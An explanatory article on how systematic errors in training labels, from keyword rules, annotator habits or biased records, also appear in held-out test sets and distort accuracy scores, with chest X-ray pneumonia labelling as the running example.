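# Labels as a hidden source of error in supervised machine learning: how training-data flaws escape held-out evaluation

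## Labels, ground truth and the held-out test

Supervised machine learning builds software from worked examples instead of hand-written rules. Each example pairs an input with an answer, called a label, and a training procedure adjusts the software until its answers come close to the labels. To test the software, developers keep back some of the labelled examples, run the finished model on them and count how often it agrees with the label. Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning "turns on one simple trick", meaning this split of the data. Most published accuracy figures for such systems come from these counts, so they depend on labels in both training and scoring.

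Large language models avoid part of this problem. They learn mostly by predicting the next word of ordinary text, which needs no human annotation (*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*). But scoring such a model against a fixed set of answers still requires labels. Many narrower tasks, such as medical coding and legal triage, also still rely on classifiers trained on experts' labels, according to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025).

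### A model that sorts X-rays

A hospital might want software to sort chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The input is the image, which a computer stores as a grid of brightness values. The developers collect, say, 10,000 old X-rays and attach a label to each, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for none. The model is a long formula, often with millions of adjustable numbers, that turns the grid into a single number between 0 and 1.

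At the start those numbers are arbitrary and the output is useless. The training program runs a batch of X-rays through the formula, compares each output with its label, computes a penalty that grows with the gap, and changes every adjustable number slightly to reduce the penalty. It repeats this many thousands of times and then freezes the numbers. Given a new X-ray with no label, the formula might return 0.83. A cut-off, perhaps 0.5, converts that output to "pneumonia", which is the model's prediction.

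No step in the procedure checks the labels against the patient's actual condition. The labels are the model's only information about pneumonia, and the penalty decreases whenever the model agrees with them, even if they are wrong. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), a paper on classifying software vulnerabilities, calls label quality "a hard ceiling" on any supervised model. That is probably too strong, since random mistakes tend to cancel out over many examples, but it is a fair warning about mistakes that follow a pattern.

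### The target and the recorded label

The hospital wants to know whether the patient has pneumonia, an infection of the lung. The answer is the **target**, written $Y^*$, which is the answer or outcome the developers want the system to predict, whether or not anyone recorded it. The **recorded label**, written $\tilde{Y}$, is the answer stored in the dataset. In a good dataset the two agree almost everywhere, but the target is a fact about the patient's lungs at a particular time, while the recorded label is an entry that some person or program had to produce.

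In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) compared labels based on images with labels based on written reports for 735 X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection. Two radiologists labelled the images without seeing the reports, and the reports without seeing the images. They labelled the "Findings" section of each report, where the original radiologist describes what is visible, separately from the "Impression" section, where the radiologist draws a conclusion. From the images, one radiologist marked pneumonia in 5 of the 735 cases and the other in none. The Findings sections yielded 36 cases and the Impressions 54.

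Some of that spread comes from caution, since the image readers marked a further 84 and 33 cases "uncertain". Some comes from a difference in information, because a radiologist writing a routine report often knows why the patient came in, and the image readers did not. Neither explanation establishes how many of the 735 patients had pneumonia, yet a developer who downloads any one of the four sets of labels gets a column of ones and zeros that looks definite.

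Practitioners usually call the label column "ground truth". Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, trace the phrase to remote sensing, where it has been used since the 1960s for measurements made at ground level, as opposed to interpretations of data gathered from a distance. The name suited those measurements, but it is also used for a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is much closer to an interpretation. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide to American regulation, gives "ground truth" as another term for the reference standard, which is the best available independent determination of the target, such as a biopsy or the judgment of an expert panel. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes an even looser usage, in which ground truth is "whatever labelers label". The phrase can therefore mean the fact itself, the best attempt to establish it, or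 the contents of the label column, and readers often cannot tell which.

Labels can lose information, as in a standard practice dataset about mushrooms that Högberg and colleagues discuss. Its labels, taken from a field guide, sort mushrooms into edible and poisonous. The compilers put mushrooms of unknown edibility in the poisonous class, and the file does not record which ones these were. Treating unknown mushrooms as poisonous is sensible for anyone thinking of eating them, but it means the "poisonous" label combines mushrooms known to be poisonous with those whose edibility is unknown. A model that reproduces the labels perfectly has learned to predict this combined class.

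Högberg and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that every ground truth is a human construction and that different choices would have produced a different one. This is hard to dispute for some tasks. Whether a sentence sounds positive or negative can depend on who reads it, and there may be no single correct answer. But a patient either has pneumonia or doesn't, whatever people choose to record in the file. Still, it follows from the argument that developers have to name the target before anyone can check whether the labels match it. "An abnormality visible on this image" and "an infection in this patient" are different targets, and the same label can be right for one and wrong for the other.

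### Where labels come from

The cheapest source of labels for everyday subjects is a crowd. ImageNet, the image collection behind much of the progress in computer vision after 2010, drew on about 49,000 workers from 167 countries, whom its creators hired through Amazon's online labour market, Mechanical Turk. The textbook chapter *Datasets*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes how the creators searched the web for a noun, collected the resulting images, and asked workers whether each image showed what the noun named. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), at least ten workers looked at each image, and the creators threw out labels on which the workers did not agree. Confirming or rejecting a suggested label is easier than naming what is in a picture, but the suggestion may also influence the workers' answers.

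Medical images call for experts, who are slow and expensive. The Radiological Society of North America and its partners labelled 26,684 chest X-rays for a 2018 competition, 6,012 of them as pneumonia, according to *Bias Analysis on Public X-Ray Image Datasets of Pneumonia and COVID-19 Patients*. Experts also differ among themselves. *Accuracy of the Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* compared the first radiology report on 169 children with suspected pneumonia against a second reading by a consultant cardiothoracic radiologist, and the two disagreed in 22% of cases. (The readers were sorting the images into World Health Organization categories, so not every disagreement was about whether the child had pneumonia at all.)

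Administrative records cost almost nothing to use as labels because someone has already filled them in for another purpose. The widely used Adult dataset takes its label, whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, from the 1994 American census. A hospital could similarly use the diagnosis code on a patient's file as the label. However, Högberg and colleagues mention that two hospitals may use the same label somewhat differently for organisational reasons that no one documented.

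Most of the large X-ray collections use a fourth method, in which a program applies rules to the text of the radiologist's report. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) prints keyword lists from two such programs. On one list, the word "infiltrate" alone counts as pneumonia but "consolidation" does not, and the other list reverses this. Both words describe how a patch of lung looks, and Fytas and colleagues note that consolidation may come from infection, fluid or bleeding. *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays* puts the estimated accuracy of the automatic labels in two of the best-known collections above 90%. But even a program that never misread a report would recover only what the radiologist wrote.

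Of the eight established public collections that Fytas and colleagues list, four rely on labels extracted automatically from reports. Those four hold about 750,000 images, compared with about 44,000 in the two that experts labelled directly from the images.

Finally, other models can produce the labels. For PadChest, a Spanish collection, physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on their work labelled the rest. Language models have since made this much easier, and *DALL* (2026) observes that people increasingly check or correct a model's labels instead of writing their own. In *RSNA Large Language Model Benchmark Dataset for Chest Radiographs of Cardiothoracic Disease*, Wei, Flanders and colleagues (2026) used one language model to extract the abnormal findings from X-ray reports and a second to sort them into twelve categories. Seventeen radiologists then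 compared the results with the images, with three reviewing each case. In 619 of 1,000 cases, the majority did not fully agree with the proposed labels. That figure overstates the outright errors, because it counts "agree mostly" together with "disagree", and because the radiologists were judging labels drawn from reports they could not see. It is still high for labels that a team with less time might have used unchecked.

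Labelling programs can also combine these methods. One of the programs in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* uses a language model in place of keyword rules, but the model's instructions still include a rule that "infiltrate" or "airspace disease" equals pneumonia.

### The held-out test

Once the 10,000 X-rays are labelled, the developers split them at random, say into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The 2,000 form the **held-out test set**, labelled examples used only to score the finished model.

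Developers hold out a test set to catch memorisation. A program that stored all 8,000 training X-rays with their labels would score 100% on those X-rays but be no use on the next patient's. The University of Cambridge's *Dataset splitting* notes that developers who knew training would cover every possible input might as well use a lookup table. Early researchers in pattern recognition often tested on the same small samples they had trained on, and a 1973 textbook by Duda and Hart, quoted in *Datasets*, already treats "testing on the training data" as a known mistake. The same passage warns of a subtler version, in which developers repeatedly refine a model in response to its test score until the test set has in effect become training data. Careful teams therefore use a third set of data for tuning and leave the test set alone until the end.

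A model's score on 2,000 old X-rays is useful only as an estimate of how it will perform on future ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions for that inference. The test items must be independent of the model. They must be separate random draws from the same source as the cases the score is supposed to describe. There must also be enough of them. With 2,000 items, a score of 92% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points either way from chance alone. The first condition is easy to break by accident, for example when one X-ray of a patient ends up in the training set and another in the test set.

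No one can test the same-source condition directly, so developers mostly try to meet it through how they build their datasets. In the government data behind MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. A poor score could therefore mean either that a model had learned badly or that the students wrote differently, so MNIST's creators mixed the two groups before splitting the data. The condition is also easy to break. When Recht and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet's test set in 2019, they followed the original procedure as closely as they could, yet existing models did about 11 to 14% worse on the new images than on the original ones. The team attributed the drop to subtle differences between the two sets of images.

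The score itself can now have a precise definition, or rather two. Write $f(x_i)$ for the model's answer on test item $i$, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then for $n$ test items

$$\text{measured accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=\tilde{y}_i\right], \qquad \text{true accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(x_i)=y^*_i\right].$$

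**Measured accuracy** is the share of test items on which the model agrees with the recorded label. **True accuracy** is the share on which it agrees with the target. Suppose a report contains the word "infiltrate", a keyword rule turns that into the label "pneumonia", and the patient in fact has fluid in the lungs from heart failure. The answer "pneumonia" then counts as correct for measured accuracy and wrong for true accuracy, and "no pneumonia" does the opposite. Anyone with the dataset can compute measured accuracy, but true accuracy requires $y^*_i$, which the dataset may not contain.

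(Either kind of accuracy needs a baseline beside it. In the competition set of 26,684 X-rays, a program that always answered "no pneumonia" would have a measured accuracy of 77%.)

Many models report a probability instead of a yes or no, and calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that assigns each of 100 patients a 15% risk of dying within 30 days. If the model is well calibrated, we would expect about 15 of them to die in that time.

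When the three conditions hold, a measured accuracy of 92% supports the prediction that the model will match the label about 92% of the time on further X-rays from the same source, labelled in the same way. But the hospital asked about infected lungs, so we still need to know what a high held-out score implies about the target.

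## Why a held-out test cannot see errors it shares with the training data

A held-out score measures how often a model agrees with labels it did not train on. The score bears on the target only as far as those labels are right, and a random split does nothing to check that. If anything, it ensures that the test labels have the same faults as the training labels. The argument has three premises:

- The test labels come from the same process as the training labels.
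- Measured accuracy counts agreement with the recorded labels.
- A flexible model learns any regular link between inputs and labels, including a regular error.

If all three hold, the test will count a model's answer as correct when it repeats a labelling error that the two sets share. For example, the keyword rule labelled some of the hospital's heart-failure patients "pneumonia" because their reports contained "infiltrate". The random split puts about four in five of their X-rays in the training set and the rest in the test set. The model learns to label X-rays like these "pneumonia". It does the same for the mislabelled patients in the test set, and the scoring program marks each answer correct because it matches the recorded label.

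The conclusion does follow from the premises, so what matters in practice is how often they are true.

### When the premises hold

When data is split at random, the training and test labels almost always come from the same process, because the labels exist before anyone divides the data. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of a standard collection of scanned documents that models sort into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. They found label errors on 10.5% of the training pages and 10.8% of the test pages. The errors also followed a pattern, as 84% of the pages they moved out of the "letter" category were memos.

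*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats each label as an imperfect measurement and divides its error into parts that come from the item, the annotator and the circumstances of the labelling. A random split spreads all of these across both the training and test sets. The same is true when a language model does the labelling. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) used a language model to write 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test items for a system that answers fixed questions about short messages, such as which department should handle a request. A second pass then chose an answer without knowing the intended one, and they kept an example only if the two answers agreed. As Khan and Misri point out, this filter cannot remove an error that both passes make.

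The premise fails when the test set is labeled separately, by a different method. If the hospital trained on keyword labels and tested on labels from radiologists who had looked at the images, the keyword rule's mistakes would show up as disagreements between the model's predictions and the test labels. Mistakes common to both labeling methods would still be hidden. For example, a radiologist who has only the image may be no better at distinguishing infection from fluid than the radiologist who wrote the original report.

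Test accuracy is by definition agreement with the test labels, so avoiding this dependence requires a different measure. Some measures ignore the labels altogether, such as the difference between the shares of men and women for whom a model predicts "pass". Wrong test labels cannot distort that difference, but it cannot replace accuracy because it does not show whether any particular prediction is correct.

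The premise about learning is the weakest of the three. Training reduces the penalty most when the model gives each kind of input the label that most inputs of that kind have. Suppose 100 training X-rays show the same pattern of fluid from heart failure. If 90 of them are labeled "pneumonia", the best output for that pattern is about 0.9, which is above the cut-off, and the model will repeat the error on new patients. If only 10 have that label, the best output is about 0.1, and the model will answer correctly. Whether the model learns the error therefore depends on whether wrong labels form a majority among inputs it treats as alike. A dataset with 3% wrong labels overall can still have a wrong majority within one kind of image.

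A **random label error** is a wrong label that nothing in the input predicts. A **systematic label error** follows a pattern in the inputs, so a model can learn it. The model may still fail to learn the error if the model is too simple or the training set has too few examples of the pattern.

Learnable errors are hard to predict, because the pattern may lie in a part of the input that nobody thought about. Larson and Leach studied documents from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and most pages carry an identification code stamped on them during the litigation. Pages with neighbouring code numbers tend to have the same label, possibly because similar documents were filed and numbered together, though the collection has no record of how the pages were numbered. When Larson and Leach erased the codes from the test pages, image models lost 2.2 to 3.6 points of measured accuracy on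 most pages. On the 3,553 pages whose label the reviewers could neither confirm nor replace with a single better one, the same models lost 11.6 to 18.3 points. The models had been using the stamps largely to reproduce labels that the page's content did not support.

### How large the gap can be

With two classes, the difference between measured and true accuracy has a simple formula. Let the **label error rate**, $\rho$, be the share of test items whose recorded label differs from the target. Let the **reproduction rate**, $r$, be the share of those mislabelled items on which the model gives the same wrong label. Let $a$ be the share of correctly labelled items on which the model agrees with the label.

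On a correctly labelled item, the recorded label and the target are the same, so the model scores the same on both measures. On a wrongly labelled item there are two possibilities. If the model repeats the wrong label, it gains a point of measured accuracy and loses one of true accuracy. If it gives the other answer, that answer must be the target, because there are only two classes, and the scoring goes the other way. Therefore

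$$\text{measured accuracy} = (1-\rho)\,a + \rho\, r,$$

$$\text{true accuracy} = (1-\rho)\,a + \rho\,(1-r),$$

and subtracting the second line from the first gives

$$\text{measured} - \text{true} = \rho\,(2r-1).$$

Suppose 10% of the hospital's 2,000 test labels are wrong, and two models each agree with 97% of the correct labels. Model A has learned to recognise pneumonia and repeats 5% of the wrong labels, while Model B has learned the labelling rule and repeats 95% of them.

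| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the label, of 1,800 correctly labelled items | 1,746 | 1,746 |
| Repeats the label, of 200 wrongly labelled items | 10 | 190 |
| Measured accuracy | 1,756 of 2,000 = 87.8% | 1,936 of 2,000 = 96.8% |
| True accuracy | 1,936 of 2,000 = 96.8% | 1,756 of 2,000 = 87.8% |

A hospital that chose by held-out score would pick Model B, which is wrong about almost four times as many patients. (How often wrong labels change the order of real models is a separate question, and the answer depends on how much their reproduction rates differ.)

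The formula does not contain $a$, so a model's skill on correctly labelled items does not affect the gap. The gap is zero when the model repeats exactly half of the wrong labels. The held-out score is too low if the model repeats fewer than half and too high if it repeats more. Random errors usually make the score too low, because a good model cannot guess which labels are wrong and mostly gives the right answer to those items too.

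The gap between measured and true accuracy cannot exceed $\rho$ in either direction, so an estimate of the label error rate is enough to bound it. If the hospital's model has a measured accuracy of 92% and 10% of the test labels are wrong, its true accuracy is between 82% and 98%. The margin of error from chance is much smaller, about 1.2 points with 2,000 items.

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem for decades, because new diagnostic tests have to be compared with older ones that are also imperfect. They call the difference between "apparent" and true performance gold standard bias. Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, gives an example in which a new test agrees with the reference 90% of the time and the reference is right 90% of the time. The new test's true sensitivity and specificity (the shares of ill and healthy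 people it classifies correctly) could then both be anywhere from 80% to 100%, and so could its accuracy.

Obradović then assumes a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that whenever the reference makes a mistake, the new test is at least as likely to repeat it as to avoid it ($r \ge 1/2$). This lowers the top of the range from 100% to 90%, so the apparent figure becomes the best case.

The assumption is plausible for rapid COVID-19 tests, which manufacturers compared with laboratory PCR tests. If a swab picks up no virus from an infected person's nose, both the PCR test and a rapid test on a swab from the same place are likely to miss the infection. The two negative results then count as agreement. One widely used rapid test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections in the study behind its American emergency authorisation. Assuming that PCR misses 10% of infections and never gives a false positive,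 Obradović estimated that the rapid test actually missed between 20% and 23.9%.

With more than two classes, a model that avoids the recorded error can still be wrong, because it may choose a third answer. The formula then needs a second quantity. Let $c$ be the share of wrongly labelled items on which the model gives the target. The gap becomes

$$\text{measured} - \text{true} = \rho\,(r-c),$$

which reduces to the earlier formula when $c = 1-r$.

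Larson and Leach tested two classifiers on 1,166 test pages to which they could assign a corrected category. LayoutLMv3, a model that reads both the text and the image of a page, gave the old wrong label on 75.8% of them and the corrected label on 15.7%. A simpler classifier that uses only word counts gave the old label on 56.8% and the corrected one on 34.6%. These pages are 3.2% of the test pages with a settled label. Multiplying that share by the difference between each classifier's two rates shows that the old labels inflate the score of LayoutLMv3 by about 1.9 points and that of the simpler classifier by about 0.7. Both effects are small, but published improvements on this collection are often smaller than one point. These estimates leave out the 3,553 pages with no settled label.

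Those pages point to a limit of the formula, which assumes that every item has a definite target. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) likewise leaves items whose true label remains ambiguous out of its corrected scores, because it is unclear how to measure corrected accuracy on them.

### Why more data from the same source does not help

Suppose the hospital collects another 200,000 X-rays, labelled in the same way. The margin of error from chance shrinks to about 0.1 points, but the gap between measured and true accuracy does not change, because $\rho(2r-1)$ does not depend on the number of items.

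A held-out test cannot detect errors it shares with the training data because nothing in the data distinguishes those wrong labels from correct ones. Suppose two hospitals have identical files of X-rays and labels. At the first, every patient whose X-ray shows a certain pattern has pneumonia and is labeled "pneumonia". At the second, every patient with that pattern has heart failure, but a keyword rule has labeled them "pneumonia". The patients have different diseases, but neither file records the difference.

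In symbols, a dataset is a sample from the joint distribution of the input $X$ and the recorded label $\tilde{Y}$. Let $R$ be the set of inputs that show the pattern. The two cases are

$$\text{labels right:}\quad Y^* = \tilde{Y} \ \text{for every input},$$

$$\text{labels wrong by a fixed rule:}\quad Y^* = \begin{cases} 1-\tilde{Y} & \text{if } X \in R,\\ \tilde{Y} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

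Both hospitals could produce the same distribution of $(X, \tilde{Y})$, so any number computed from the inputs and recorded labels alone has the same distribution in both cases. This includes the cross-validation score, for which each part of the data takes a turn as the test set, and the average score over a thousand random reshuffles. The true accuracies still differ. If 5% of the X-rays fall in $R$ and a model gives the recorded label on all of them, a measured accuracy of 95% corresponds to a true accuracy of 95% in the first hospital and 90% in the second.

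When test labels share the errors in the training labels, the data do not, in statistical terms, identify the quantity of interest. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a larger training sample does not reduce the bias from learning on wrong outcomes. As an extreme example, if a programmer swapped the ones and zeros throughout the label column, a model trained on part of that file and tested on the rest could have a measured accuracy of 97% while being correct for only 3% of patients.

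Someone who opened a few images would notice the swap within minutes, but they would be using knowledge from outside the file, which the argument does not rule out. The argument also does not show that any particular set of labels is wrong, since the first hospital's labels were fine. It applies fully only to errors that follow a fixed rule. Random errors leave contradictions in the data, such as two nearly identical X-rays with different labels. An analyst can find these using only the dataset, but cannot tell from the contradiction alone which label is wrong, or whether the two patients really differed.

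In *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022) tested what happens when developers respond to a problem by collecting more labels of the same kind. They used the Adult dataset, which labels people as high or low earners from census data, and supposed that the real target was something income measures badly for women, such as the pay a person's skills deserve. To simulate that target, they gave randomly chosen low-earning women the positive label until women and men had the same share of positive labels. They then trained models on the original labels, starting with 10 examples and adding up to 200 more, which an algorithm chose partly to reduce unfairness between the groups.

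The model was more accurate for women than for men when scored against the recorded labels, and the difference shrank as the training set grew. It was less accurate for women when scored against the simulated target, and that difference grew with more training data. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten random splits, so the result from the recorded labels came with a confidence interval and would have looked like solid evidence that the extra data was helping.

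The simulated target is somewhat artificial, because Li and colleagues picked the women at random, and a model cannot predict a random choice. But they found the same pattern in 1,471 tweets labeled by human annotators. As a deliberate worst case, they gave each tweet the label from whichever annotator was most biased against African American English, then compared these labels with ones from annotators instructed to consider context. As the training set grew, the accuracy gap between dialects approached zero when measured against the biased labels but widened when measured against the better ones.

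### Experiments with bias added on purpose

Ordinary datasets don't include the true labels, so the size of the problem is hard to study. Researchers can instead start with labels that seem trustworthy, corrupt a copy by a known rule, and score every model against both versions. In *No evaluation without fair representation*, Legast, Calders and Fouss (2025) did this with records of student performance.

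Legast and colleagues used four datasets for predicting whether a student will pass. One covers 649 students on a Portuguese language course, and a second is a subset of 532 of them with equal numbers of boys and girls and equal pass rates. The other two come from the Open University, with 7,040 students on a science and technology course and 7,632 on a social science course. Men and women already had similar pass rates in all four datasets, and the researchers treated the original labels as fair.

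To create label bias, they lowered the scores behind the labels for male students and applied the pass mark again. The biased score $S_b$ is

$$S_b = S - \beta \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N,$$

where $S$ is the original score, $A$ is 1 for male students and 0 for the others, "scale" is half the distance between the lowest and highest scores, and $N$ is a small random disturbance. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the bias, which in the comparison of test labels ran from 0 to 0.9. If grades ran from 0 to 20 and $\beta$ were 0.3, a boy would lose 3 points, so a boy with 12 would drop to 9 and fall below the pass mark of 10. Everything else in his record would stay the same.

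Legast and colleagues trained three kinds of model (a neural network, a decision tree and a random forest, which combines many decision trees) on the biased labels. They trained each kind without any bias reduction and then with each of eight methods for reducing bias. They divided the data into ten parts, used each part in turn as the test set, and scored every model twice on the same test students, once against the biased labels and once against the original ones.

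Accuracy and the two fairness measures that depend on correct answers differed between the two scorings. The two measures that use only the model's predictions were identical, because changing a test label cannot change a prediction.

On the science and technology course, where men were 82% of the students, the two best methods for reducing bias, judged by the original labels, were versions of reject option classification. This technique takes the predictions the model is least sure of and changes them in favour of the penalised group. Against the biased test labels, the same two methods seemed to do badly on both accuracy and fairness. Three other methods did well against the biased labels but lost a lot of accuracy against the original ones. One of them hides the student's sex from the model, which helps little when most of the training labels are wrong in the same direction.

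Models A and B behave in the same way. A method that undoes the penalty passes exactly the men whom the biased test labels wrongly fail, and the scoring program counts each of those corrections as a mistake. The held-out score therefore gets worse as the method corrects more of the errors.

When Legast and colleagues scored the models in these experiments on the original labels, several methods improved both fairness and accuracy, and the trade-off between the two that many researchers believe is unavoidable disappeared. At least some of the trade-offs in earlier studies may therefore come from scoring corrected models against uncorrected labels.

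The size of the effect depended on how many people the bias applied to. Less than 12% of the social science students were men, so even strong bias hardly changed the models' overall results, although it was clearly visible in the results for men. A small change in an overall score can therefore hide a large error about a minority.

These experiments cover only one kind of prediction and one kind of error, a penalty against a single group, and some of the bias levels are probably higher than those found in practice. The experiments also assume that the original labels are fair, but they would work with any reasonable starting point because they compare two known versions of the labels. Legast and colleagues also looked for a way to infer the fair scores from the biased ones and concluded that the relationships they found were not enough, as one would expect from the identification argument.

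### Robustness to label noise

There is good evidence that deep learning models tolerate wrong labels rather well, so label errors may seem unimportant. When Khan and Misri replaced 10% of their training labels with random wrong ones, accuracy changed by 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points when they replaced 20% of the labels, and by 8.7 points at 40%.

However, Khan and Misri added errors only to the training labels and scored every model on unaltered test labels. The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* describes accuracy on clean and unbiased examples as a typical measure of robustness. Testing on clean labels is the right way to find out whether a training method copes with errors, but a developer whose only labels are doubtful has no clean test set.

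Most of this evidence also concerns random errors, and a model that is robust to random errors has a low reproduction rate, like Model A. The held-out score makes such a model look worse than it is. *Evaluation of Protein-protein Interaction Predictors with Noisy Partially Labeled Data Sets* (2015) describes a random forest trained to predict which proteins interact, using data that listed some real interactions as negatives. The model scored poorly against test labels with the same fault. After the researchers corrected only the test labels, it scored about as well as a model trained on correct labels.

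Errors with a pattern do more damage than random ones. Khan and Misri also replaced 20% of the training labels with the wrong answer that models most often confuse with the right one. This lowered the score by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as random errors at the same rate. They compared only one training run of each kind, and they used the test items to identify which answers models confuse, which may exaggerate the difference. But they still chose at random which examples to corrupt, so the correct label remained the majority in each category. A fixed rule that mislabels every example of a certain kind removes that majority and would probably be worse. *Detecting and refurbishing ground truth errors during training* (2026) reports a similar difference for a network that outlines structures in ultrasound images of the heart. The network performed surprisingly well when the training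 outlines contained random errors and deteriorated more when the errors were systematic.

A developer who relies on the ordinary test set may not notice this kind of damage. When Larson and Leach retrained their models on corrected labels, scores on the corrected test pages rose by at most 4.5 points. On 1,002 documents from other sources, the image models improved by 10.0 to 15.7 points. LayoutLMv3 rose from 83.7% to 97.2%, almost entirely because of handwritten pages. Trained on the original labels, it had recognised between 16% and 31% of the handwritten pages in the new documents, depending on the training run. With corrected labels, it recognised 93%. The new documents also differ from the old ones in age and subject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, but the held-out score of 94.8% did not reveal a failure that large.

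Even random label errors can do harm that a held-out test doesn't detect, if the hospital uses the model's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no answers. Suppose a labelling program flips 10% of all labels at random. Among patients who certainly have pneumonia, 90% are now labelled as having it, so a well-trained model gives them a probability of 0.9. For the same reason, it gives patients who certainly don't have pneumonia a probability of 0.1. The model passes a calibration check on the held-out set because the test labels were flipped at the same rate. But if the hospital sends patients home only when their predicted risk is below 5%, it will never send anyone home. Khan and Misri saw a milder form of this effect. In every run with added errors, the model's average confidence was lower than its accuracy on the untouched test labels.

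## Which labelling flaws carry over into the test set

A labelling flaw escapes a held-out test when a model can predict the error from the input and the test labels share the error's cause. Whether they share it depends on how developers build the test set, so two test sets from the same collection can differ. CheXpert contains 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital, labelled by a program that applies rules to radiologists' reports. According to *VisualCheXbert* (2021), it also has a test set of 500 studies that radiologists labelled from the images alone. But far more of the images have automatic labels, and some researchers test on those. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* divided 157,865 of them by patient and kept 29,318 for testing, with the program's labels.

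The table sorts six common flaws, assuming that developers split one labelled dataset at random.

| Flaw | Can a model predict the error? | Do the test labels share its cause? | Effect on the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated slips | No | Yes, but on unrelated items | Too low |
| Confusion between similar classes | Only if annotators lean one way | Yes | Too low, or too high where they lean |
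| Errors by a rule or another model | Often | Yes | Too high where the input reveals the error |
| Annotator habits | Yes | Yes, if the same people produced the test items | Correct about the labels, too high as a measure of skill |
| Untested patients recorded as healthy | Yes, if testing depends on recorded characteristics | Yes | Missed cases count as correct |
| Contested judgements settled by vote | Yes, if the outvoted opinions follow a pattern | Yes | Measures agreement with the majority only |

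### Isolated slips

Slips such as a tired radiologist ticking the wrong box or a clerk mistyping a code are probably a small part of the labelling problem in medical images. *Caveats in Generating Medical Imaging Labels from Radiology Reports* (2019) compared the reports on 1,000 chest X-rays with expert readings of the images. In 239 cases the report was normal but the image reading was not, and in 194 the reverse was true. When two radiologists reviewed a selection of these cases, they found few outright errors, most of them due to fatigue.

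Models cope well with random label errors in training data. In *Fault Lines*, Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025) flipped training labels in 15 tabular datasets, such as records of hospital stays and loan applications, and trained 22 kinds of model on them. Robust-GBDT, a decision-tree method built for noisy labels, averaged 85.4% accuracy with the original labels and 84.3% when 30 to 40% of them were randomly flipped. The test labels seem to have been left unchanged. If they had been flipped at the same rates, the same model would have scored only about 60%.

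The arithmetic explains this tolerance. Let $p$ be the share of people with a given profile who have high blood pressure, and let each label flip with probability $q$. The share labelled as having it becomes

$$p(1-q) + (1-p)q = \tfrac{1}{2} + (1-2q)\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right),$$

which stays on the same side of one half as $p$ whenever $q$ is below one half. If $p$ is 60% and 30% of labels flip, 54% of the labels still read "high blood pressure", so the best yes-or-no answer hasn't changed. At $q = 50\%$ the labels contain no information, and that is where performance in these experiments deteriorated significantly.

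Flips in only one direction, by contrast, can change the majority label. Suppose labels change only from "high blood pressure" to "healthy", and only for poor people, perhaps because they see a doctor less often. With the same 30% flip rate, the share of poor people with this profile who are labelled "high blood pressure" falls from 60% to 42%. Most are now labelled "healthy", so a well-trained model will give the wrong answer.

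Jackson and colleagues tested this kind of error too. They flipped 30% of the labels in one subgroup, or about 7% of all labels, mostly in one direction. They measured performance partly by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. ResNet, a neural network, lost 4.4% of its AUC on average. Random flips caused a similar loss, about 5%, only when they affected 30 to 40% of all labels.

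Overall scores can also hide the harm. On an unemployment dataset, accuracy stayed near 97% under the one-directional errors, but the gap between racial groups in the share of unemployed people that logistic regression identified rose from about 0.16 to 0.79. Only around 3.5% of the records describe unemployed people, so a model can miss most of them and still be 97% accurate.

Jackson and colleagues use "correlated noise" for errors that occur only when two conditions hold at once. This noise barely affected overall performance but could sharply increase unfairness in small subgroups. In data on American colleges, 6.5% of the records met both conditions. Raising the flip rate among them from 10% to 40% more than tripled one measure of unequal error rates. The starting value may have been small, but overall accuracy would not have shown the increase even with perfect test labels.

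### Confusion between similar classes

Some classes are so similar that annotators choose between them almost arbitrarily. ChestX-ray14, a collection of 112,120 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, has separate labels for pneumonia, consolidation and infiltration. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, the radiologist Oakden-Rayner (2019) notes that doctors can rarely tell these apart without clinical information. He reviewed 50 images from each class and accepted any label that was at all plausible, but this was only 60% of the pneumonia labels, 66% of the infiltration labels and 80% of the consolidation labels.

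Oakden-Rayner found no pattern in which of the three labels an image received. If there is none, a model can learn that an image belongs to one of the three classes but not which one, and its held-out score will be too low.

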